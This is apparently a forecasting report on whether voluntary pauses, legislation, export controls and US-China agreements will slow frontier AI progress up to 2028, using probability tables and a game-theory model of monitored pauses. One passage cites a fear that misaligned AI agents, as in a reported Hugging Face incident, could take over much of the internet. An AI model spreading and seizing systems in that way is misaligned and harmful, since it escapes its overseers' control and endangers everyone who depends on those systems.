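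Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A bipartisan House draft from June would have required audits of four leading developers twice a year and suspended state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

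The White House instead chose a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed on 29 September to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The administration was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Two months later, Amodei was still proposing principles for a future federal law.

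The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in regulating AI companies. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations, and must then assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can fine companies and order them to withdraw a model from the European market, but it has no power to set a general limit on how fast they improve models elsewhere.

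Britain's government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but still relies on voluntary cooperation with its AI Security Institute. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, and exempt research that companies do not offer to the public.

Rules on release do little to slow the frontier, so a forecaster should check whether a new law covers training and internal use before expecting it to cause delay. Amodei's November proposal covers them because it includes a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, but the Senate draft's power to block models might not.

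### What happened to other technologies

The closest precedent for a self-imposed pause by researchers is the recombinant DNA moratorium. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because the results might include dangerous bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules in February 1975. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years. The biotechnology company Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, so the moratorium did not delay the technology's main uses for long.

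The moratorium held because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and they lost little by waiting. AI is similar in that only a few developers work at the frontier and some of them are asking for restraint. But AI developers depend on investors and customers, so they would lose far more by waiting. At the present pace, a seven-month halt would mean about 9 index points of lost progress, far more than from any interruption in 2026.

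Nuclear power slowed for much longer. American utilities cancelled nearly every reactor they ordered after 1973, and the US regulator approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and stricter safety rules contributed, but orders had already fallen sharply because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Utilities could also burn coal or gas. France kept building reactors, and China later built many. The comparison suggests that caution has most effect when a technology is already losing money. If investors lost confidence in AI, strict rules would meet less resistance, but the slowdown would have two causes, and a forecaster should not count it twice.

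The European Union held back on genetically modified crops while other markets went ahead. It approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow very few. Consumers saw little benefit in them, and importers could still buy modified animal feed. The area planted worldwide grew from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019. If Europe restricted AI in the same way, Europeans would get some products later, but American and Chinese developers could continue.

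Restraint has been most durable for human germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 called clinical use irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018 and later went to prison. More than 70 countries prohibit the practice, while laboratory research on embryos continues in some of them. Few families need germline editing, because screening embryos already prevents most inherited diseases. AI is in much wider demand and, unlike germline editing, can give a country a military advantage.

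These four cases overstate the chance of restraint, because they are well known for having involved it. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a case where restraint failed. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned exports of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took out machines and blueprints until Britain repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has restrained countries imperfectly without stopping proliferation, more than the regulation of nuclear power, because AI promises both great wealth and military advantage. They think regulation could delay very fast economic growth but is unlikely to prevent it.

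The precedents are therefore better evidence for a months-long pause among a few developers than for one lasting decades. Only the recombinant DNA moratorium stopped frontier research, while the others mainly limited construction, planting or clinical use.

### Reasons to expect more restraint, or less

Competition is the main reason to expect little restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers increasingly think they may need to slow down, but that doing so alone would put any of them at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks this model is wrong because, if the danger is great enough, a company benefits from stopping even when its rivals continue, and stopping makes it easier for them to stop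 too.

Anthropic's position lies between the two. The company says it expects to slow down if others verifiably do. If so, the problem is more one of trust than of conflicting interests, and better verification would make restraint more likely. In a true prisoner's dilemma, verification would help only if cheating also carried a penalty.

Governments also have reasons not to restrict AI development. Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, unrestrained Chinese projects will overtake them, creating a serious national security risk. He also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of even a one-year delay, as his father did from a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of a slower pace reply that a badly controlled system could do far more harm than delay, and that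 progress would still be very fast.

Incidents and public opinion put pressure on governments and companies to hold back. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. In an October AP-NORC poll, most American adults said that AI is developing too fast. Berkowitz describes legislators begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. But White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers worldwide still disagree about how to balance safety and innovation.

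Critics also suspect that developers ask for rules because the rules would benefit them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that otherwise their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei about AI's risks partly as commercial positioning. A shared limit could protect the leading companies from competition, and a reputation for safety can attract customers and investors. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its waiting period, although the rise may have had other causes.

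Some evidence counts against a purely commercial motive. OpenAI gave up an October release and, according to Berkowitz, postponed its public share offering to work on safety. Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt most start-ups, because they would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Companies could have both commercial and safety motives, and a forecaster does not have to decide between them. A company acting mainly out of commercial interest would accept short delays, or longer ones that also apply to its rivals. That matches what developers have done so far, so their statements are stronger evidence for a shared limit than for a long pause by one company.

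### Putting a probability on deliberate caution

One simple starting point is the rule of succession. If an event has not happened in n years, the rule puts the chance of at least one occurrence in the next m years at

m / (n + m + 1)

In the 3.7 years after the 2023 letter, no leading developer is known to have stopped all frontier training for three months. The rule gives about a 31% chance of such a pause by the end of 2028. The estimate is high because the record is short and the rule starts by assuming that a pause was as likely as not in any given year. It also covers a pause by just one company, which would hardly delay frontier progress if its rivals continued.

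A better estimate comes from looking at the ways a limit could, by the end of 2028, delay frontier capability itself by at least three months. Each route requires three things to happen, and the table multiplies their probabilities, which are judgements based on the record above.

| Route | A limit becomes possible | It covers development | It costs at least three months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
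| Ordinary legislation | 40%: Congress passes a frontier AI law | 40% | 40% | 6% |
| Response to a much worse incident | 40%: such an incident occurs | 40% | 50% | 8% |
| Agreement between companies | 25%: all the leaders agree on a limit | 60% | 30% | 5% |

If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 18%. But they overlap, since a serious incident would also make legislation more likely, and the inputs are rough, so a range of 10% to 30% is reasonable. Perhaps only 4 of those 18 points should go to a delay of a year or more, because no precedent suggests that rivals would easily accept one. Further interruptions lasting a few weeks are almost certain, but they should delay new capabilities by only days or weeks.

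Congress has considered strong drafts but enacted none, and the president can still veto bills despite the Democrats' midterm victory. Companies could act faster. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If other companies want legal protection, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to approve voluntary agreements between competitors without a new statute.

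The estimate should change quickly if one of these steps happens. For example, if Congress passed a law that clearly covered training and internal use, the estimate for the first route would rise from 6% to 40% and the total to about 47%. Another statement from company leaders would barely change the total, but it should rise much more if a leading developer stopped all frontier training for three months while its rivals continued.

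## Estimating the effects of restricted exchange between countries

No government has capped frontier training at home, but the United States has restricted the chips that Chinese developers can buy since October 2022. Export controls like these are one form of fractured governance, in which countries may also limit foreign researchers, share less research, adopt separate technical standards or ban each other's models. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States, so the United States is the leader here and China the follower. A barrier can greatly slow the follower without changing frontier growth. The table gives the most likely effects.

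| Restriction | Path to capability | Leader | Follower | World average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Less compute for training and experiments | Unchanged or slightly faster | Slower | Slower |
| Limits on foreign researchers | Fewer skilled staff in leading companies | Slightly slower | May gain staff | Slightly slower |
| Less joint and open research | Ideas spread later or not at all | Slightly slower | Slower | Slower |
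| Separate technical standards | Developers adapt software and tests twice | Little change | Slower | Slightly slower |
| Bans on foreign models | Users and developers lose models to build on | Little change | Slower if cut off from stronger models | Slower, mainly in use |

### How far Chinese models trail

A forecaster needs to know the follower's current lag before estimating how much restrictions would add to it. Most published figures for 2026 are between four and eight months.

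| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Open models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
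| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. CAISI had tested DeepSeek's model in April. The British estimate is reported by The Decoder. The last row covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese, but the comparison is not strictly between countries.

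Estimates of the lag vary partly because analysts can define it differently. New models appear weeks or months apart and rarely have equal scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can count from the nearest frontier model scoring below the Chinese one, which overstates the lag, or from the nearest one above, which understates it. Instead, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both series and measure the distance between them. Converting points into months causes similar problems. Epoch AI puts the open-weight lag at four months but also at 8 index points, which would take more than six months at 15 points a year.

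Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led to much lower estimates of the US lead over China in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks and cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who said K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months.

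Harder tests do not support a gap of weeks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. How far GLM-5.2 trails Anthropic's Mythos Preview depends heavily on the test. It scored 98.6% against Mythos Preview's 99.5% on one set of school-competition mathematics problems, but 41.7% against 80.1% on a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language. The mathematics test is saturated, so it barely separates the two models, and developers cannot train on the answers to a private test.

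A reasonable central estimate of the gap between public American and Chinese models at the end of 2026 is six months, with a range of four to eight. The gap may be larger if unreleased models are included, since Anthropic's best internal model was months ahead of its public ones in November, but Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

### Chip controls and the compute gap

China has far less AI compute than the United States. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, American sites had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and Chinese sites about 15%. The gap also appears in individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 16 times as large.

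At the recent growth rate of frontier training runs, a 16-fold difference in compute amounts to a lag of nearly two years. But Kimi K2 Thinking matched a score that American models had reached only about seven months earlier. Chinese developers have therefore made up for much of the missing compute, so forecasters should not convert a compute gap directly into a capability gap.

Chinese companies got around American export restrictions partly by renting American chips abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should stop companies from using data centres in third countries in this way, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips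 to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100 or 330 B200 chips.

That threshold is low for frontier work. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 750 H100s would take more than five months to train Kimi K2 Thinking and about seven years to train GPT-5. The chips would still be useful for small experiments and serving customers, and a developer might be able to combine several sites.

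Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might divert them to China. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt.

The exemption could help the leader. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in November, from $7.72 to $7.19. Many things affect that price, but American developers can rent more chips if Chinese companies have to give them up.

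People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas compute. By the formula used earlier for cuts in compute, a twofold slowdown corresponds to losing about 60% of compute, which is plausible for a company that relies heavily on foreign data centres. But the twelve-month estimate came from anonymous insiders only a week after the rule took effect, and it assumes a complete cut-off that the rule may not achieve.

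If the time between Moonshot's releases doubled from six months to a year, the effect on its lag would depend on how much each model improved. If each new model still came as close to the frontier at release as the last, the company's average lag would grow by only three months, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. If each model improved only as much as before, Moonshot would progress at half speed and fall another six months behind every year.

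### Training on American models

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which shows how distillation spread from academic experiments into industry. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further, so an expensive answer from an American model can be reused many times as training data.

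On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

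The two sides disagree about how much distillation matters. AsiaOne quotes a US official who says Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Training the same model with and without outputs from American models could settle this, but no company has published such an experiment at the frontier.

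The delays of autumn 2026 are the closest available evidence of these effects. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to one of The Business Times' sources. This suggests that distillation matters, but the same source expects the new chip rule to cause further delay, which will make the two effects hard to separate. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot switched to those models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, so a block by two companies does not fully prevent distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure on both chips and access to models.

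Blocking distillation has little direct effect on the leader's capability, because the leader gains nothing technically when others copy its answers. It could even help the leader by protecting revenue that funds research. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. If they are right, blocking it would slow China at first but might later make Chinese developers more inventive.

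### Researchers and shared ideas

Limits on foreign researchers are the restriction most likely to slow frontier AI progress, because American companies and universities depend on these researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top-tier researchers at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Most of those who come seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 still did.

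If new visa rules caused the leading American developers to lose a fifth of their research staff, research effort would fall by only about 3%, based on the AI Futures Model's estimate for coding labour. Researchers who choose the experiments probably matter more. If effort rises with the 0.6 power of their number, leaving an exponent of 0.4 for compute, losing a fifth of them would reduce effort by about 13%. Better algorithms supply roughly 45% of the growth in effective compute, so overall progress would slow by about 1.5% to 6%.

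The real effect could be smaller, because companies can employ the same people in other countries and AI does a growing share of the work. It could be larger if a few exceptional people produce most of the important ideas. Researchers who went home would help Chinese developers, so the world's total research effort would fall by less than America's.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an American restriction, imposed by letter that year, that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not quickly identify which users were foreign, especially those working legally in the United States, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Customers lost access, but frontier training could continue. If such a rule also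 barred a developer's foreign staff from using its models for research, it would slow the leader directly.

Evidence on joint research suggests that China and the US both benefit from it, but this is weak evidence about frontier AI. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, analysed more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers. They compared matched papers and found that joint work had more impact than work by either country without the other, though joint papers were still relatively rare. Some of this difference may arise because stronger teams are more likely to collaborate and because a paper with authors in two countries has two audiences to cite it. Leading companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so a fall in joint papers is a poor guide to how fast their models improve.

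Open models and code carry ideas between countries even without joint projects. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that researchers in China and the United States engage with Chinese open models at similar rates, and that researchers at American companies use them in published work. American patents almost never refer to these models, but this may reflect lawyers' caution more than a lack of use, in which case patent data would understate the exchange.

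### Standards and bans on foreign models

Separate technical standards mostly raise costs. A developer who moves from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, for example, has to adapt low-level software written for Nvidia. If countries also required different safety tests or data formats, companies would have to prepare the same model twice. That would slow the model's spread, especially to small countries, but a company can postpone foreign launches without postponing its next training run. No one has a good estimate of the delay in months, and a forecaster can assume no delay at the frontier until developers report moving research staff to compliance work.

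Bans on Chinese models would affect American users first. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. The chairs called this adoption a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

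A ban would make some products more expensive or worse, but the leading developers would lose little because they train their own models, and they could even gain customers. It would affect research more at universities and smaller companies that build on open weights, but any ideas they no longer produced would be a small loss to frontier development.

Governments can't withdraw models that people have already downloaded. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing finished ones, and that China cannot recall copies held abroad. Outside developers can also improve those copies. Jin and colleagues found that within each size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official release, with the largest gains for small models.

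### Rivalry and adaptation

Restrictions usually accompany rivalry, which can speed up the leader. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a rival's strength leads a country both to invest more in its own AI, which speeds up world progress, and to try to degrade the rival's, which slows it. A small increase in investment would be enough to cancel a small loss. If restrictions slowed the leader by 5%, the formula for compute cuts implies that about 7% more compute would restore the old pace. At fourfold growth a year, the leading developers add that much in less than three weeks.

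We lack clean evidence of how much rivalry between countries increases AI spending. Investment rose sharply after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but companies also had growing revenue and many customers waiting for compute. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (GO-Science, 2026) treats cooperation between countries as a separate uncertainty from capability. Cooperation is weak in one scenario where progress slows and in another where progress accelerates sharply amid a race. Forecasters should likewise not infer a slowdown from bad relations alone.

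Controls may also push the follower to adapt. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied repositories of language-model code, a usual first step in modifying it, around major American policy events. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per repository associated with China and by 0.012 per repository associated with the United States. The difference was greatest around export controls on compute. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards cheaper fine-tuning, compression and more efficient ways of running models. These associations don't prove that the controls caused the changes, especially since Chinese interest in open models was already growing.

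Z.ai's GLM-5.4 may be a recent case. The company released it in late November, while GLM-5.5 was delayed, and says a new design lets a model with 750 billion parameters match ones with two to three trillion. Such savings make losing chips less harmful. If Chinese developers publish their methods, American companies can apply them to far more compute, so restrictions could help the leader both by slowing the follower and by leading to methods the leader can use. Earlier research that Jin and colleagues cite also found that controls encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology. Domestic chips would weaken the controls over time, but the factories take years to build, so these chips matter more for 2030 than for 2027.

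### A worked example

Suppose Chinese models trail by 6 months and the frontier gains 15 index points a year. New restrictions halve China's pace for one year, which doubles its lag to 12 months. China then returns to its old pace. In the table, points are measured from today's frontier, and the average weights both countries equally.

| Year | Frontier | China, 6-month lag | China, restricted | Average, no restrictions | Average, restricted |
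|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| 1 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 22.5 | 15 | 26.3 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 45 | 37.5 | 30 | 41.3 | 37.5 |

Restrictions do not change the frontier column, but they delay every later Chinese capability by six months and the average of the two countries by three. Progress therefore slows in China in the first year, and the average slows to a lesser extent. If the average is weighted by use and most of the world uses American models, it falls by less than this.

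The frontier slows only if the leader had relied on the follower. Let f be the share of the leader's progress that comes from foreign ideas or staff, and c the fraction of that contribution which restrictions remove and the leader cannot replace. The leader's slowdown factor is then

N = 1 / (1 − f · c)

If a tenth of American progress depended on Chinese ideas and restrictions removed half of that tenth, N would be 1.05. After two years the frontier would be 1.5 points below trend, a delay of about five weeks. It is hard to believe that restrictions could remove a third of the leader's progress, as they would have to do to slow the frontier by a third, when Chinese models trail by months and much of the growth comes from American compute.

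A slowdown factor of 1.00 to 1.05 is therefore a reasonable central range for the frontier through 2028. There is perhaps a 5% chance that restricted exchange alone delays frontier capability by three months or more in that period, mostly through severe limits on foreign staff. An interruption in the supply of chips or chipmaking equipment to American companies could slow progress much more, but it belongs in the forecast of chip supply, and counting it here too would overstate the total slowdown.

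### Evidence of a global slowdown

To show a global slowdown, the frontier would have to fall below its old trend at several American developers while their R&D compute kept growing. A longer Chinese lag, fewer joint papers or fewer models on sale in one country would not be evidence of a global slowdown. A 5% slowdown would leave the frontier only 0.75 points below trend after a year. Detecting it from the index alone would take about four years, because a model's score has an uncertainty of 3 points.

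The pattern of the slowdown could identify the cause sooner. Restricted exchange would be a likely cause if developers with many foreign researchers slowed more than others after a visa restriction, or if progress weakened first in areas where American teams had relied on Chinese publications. Chinese progress would also have to be no faster than before, because if researchers and ideas had merely moved to China, its models would start to close the gap and could eventually set the frontier. Leading companies could help by disclosing which methods in their new models first appeared abroad and how many research posts they could not fill. Without such data, we can only guess the value of f in the formula above.

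## Judging whether a slowdown would hold between rival countries

A government that restrains its own AI companies may lose its lead to a country that does not, and countries that distrust each other find it hard to slow down together. How long a slowdown lasts therefore depends on how fast a rival can catch up and how well each country can check on the other. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models both factors together.

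### How long a leader can pause alone

The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 between those points at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (x · K)^0.5

where K is a country's compute, x is the share it spends on capability research and φ(F) is research productivity. Productivity rises tenfold over the period because better models help with research. Compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of the distance in the last three.

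The follower, at capability F_B, advances in two ways:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ · (F − F_B)

The last term is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. In Gan's main calibration, the follower starts six months behind, δ is 10.6%, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. Suppose a follower is 6 points behind and gains one point a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader stops, the gap is still 3.5 points after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.8 after nine. It closes after about twelve. A follower that gained the whole point from its own research would need only six months. At constant research speed, the catch-up time is

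T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, here 4.

The main calibration assumes a catch-up time of 12 months, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project and used to work out how much diffusion it implies. The resulting follower does very little research on its own, only as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. China has far more compute than that, about a fifth of the American total measured by supercomputers or a sixteenth measured by training runs. Under the model's square-root rule, those fractions give 45% and 25% of the leader's research capacity. Gan's nearest cases, at 42% and 27%, have catch-up times of 7.6 and 9.1 months. With the leader's full compute, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. Seven to nine months is therefore a better estimate than twelve of how long the United States could halt alone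 before losing its lead.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. This takes only 0.86% of the leader's compute against Gan's weak follower. The same formula gives about 3% against a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and 10% against one with a fifth. The 15% cap on research compute that Larsen and Dean examined would therefore preserve an American lead, though a smaller one.

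A country that slows down alone can also raise the risk for everyone. When both countries race in the model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader, with continued safety research, cuts it to 29%. But a monthly risk ceiling raises it to 97%, and a waiting period before using new AI models for research raises it to 87%. Both of these measures slow the leader late, when AI models are most dangerous, and let the follower catch up.

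### What an agreement requires

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Gan gives each country a payoff of 3.2 for a secret advance that its rival does not answer, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances.

Monitoring must make cheating unattractive. Let m be the monthly rate at which inspectors would detect a secret programme, and w the number of months in which the other country can still respond in time. A country that gets caught falls back to the race payoff of 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

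m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w

Each country must also do better under monitored restraint than in a race. Mutual restraint gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, but monitoring at rate m lowers that payoff by 27m, so neither will accept a rate above 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

With a 12-month window, the minimum rate gives only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. In the model, that is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a cautious government might not accept a 68% chance that an attempt would succeed. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the maximum either country would pay for.

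### Why the agreement has a limited life

Chips keep accumulating during the pause (a compute overhang), so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes the same gap sooner. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the burden of deterrence outweighs the benefit of cooperation. The table shows how changing one input shifts that date.

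| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Responding to a violation takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has 27% of the leader's research capacity | 8.0 |
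| Follower has 42% of the leader's research capacity | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute | Never |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating. At half the monitoring cost, the time left in the planned 36-month pause at month 31.8 is too short for a secret programme to catch up, and cooperation does not fail at that point.

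The date depends on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every year, as the supply forecast projects for leading developers from 2028, the equations imply that the time until that date would at least double, putting it after the end of the 36-month pause. In the model, an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would remove the time limit.

### Which conclusions survive other assumptions

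The six-month lag, the 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader developing at full speed are judgements from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the rate of compute growth, the square-root rule and the cost of monitoring, and had no evidence for how much governments value survival or control.

Doubling the takeoff period hardly changes the date, but the follower's lag behind the leader matters a great deal. Without diffusion, an agreement can start only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind when it has as much compute as the leader, or at least 4.9 months behind when it has a quarter as much.

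Whether the agreement holds also depends on the level of risk. The main example assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint and 40% in a race, which are milder figures than those in the 75% scenario. Under that scenario's risks, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching its rival cheating. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25%, there is less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement fails within days at the original monitoring cost.

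The benefit of a mutual pause also depends on what happens when one country finishes first. Gan assumes that this ends the danger from the other country's AI, which leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe after a two-year mutual pause. If the other country keeps developing its AI after that, the chance is 79%. The game also assumes that overtaking the paused leader, even temporarily, is decisive. In the calibration, a follower that cheats throughout the pause still reaches the final level of capability after the leader, so cheating would achieve little if only finishing first mattered.

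In every variation that starts with some time to respond, that time is shorter after two years. The conclusion that response time shrinks is therefore sound as long as compute keeps growing, but month 18.9 is not a reliable estimate of how long a treaty would last.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes Plan A, the group's proposal for a slowdown agreement between the United States and China. In the scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They raise a shared limit on capability during the early 2030s, then pause from 2035 to 2040 at about the level of the best human experts. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

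*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two countries would enforce a slowdown. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries could audit. The group behind the scenario estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips.

Gan's dates do not apply directly to Plan A, because the pause in Gan's model comes at the start of the takeoff and Plan A's comes near the end. Plan A would also keep the two countries nearly equal in capability, which leaves less time to respond to cheating. But a country that broke the agreement could use only its hidden chips, whereas a cheating country in Gan's model uses its whole research programme.

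By Gan's equations, a secret project with 1.5% of the leader's initial compute, all of it used for research, would need about 15 years to make the progress that the leader makes in 18 months at full speed. If the hidden stock doubled every six months, the project would need only three and a half years. Controlling new chips therefore matters more than finding the last of the old ones. This calculation leaves out any ideas the project could take from research elsewhere. The AI Futures Project estimates that a dangerous secret project would take more than a decade.

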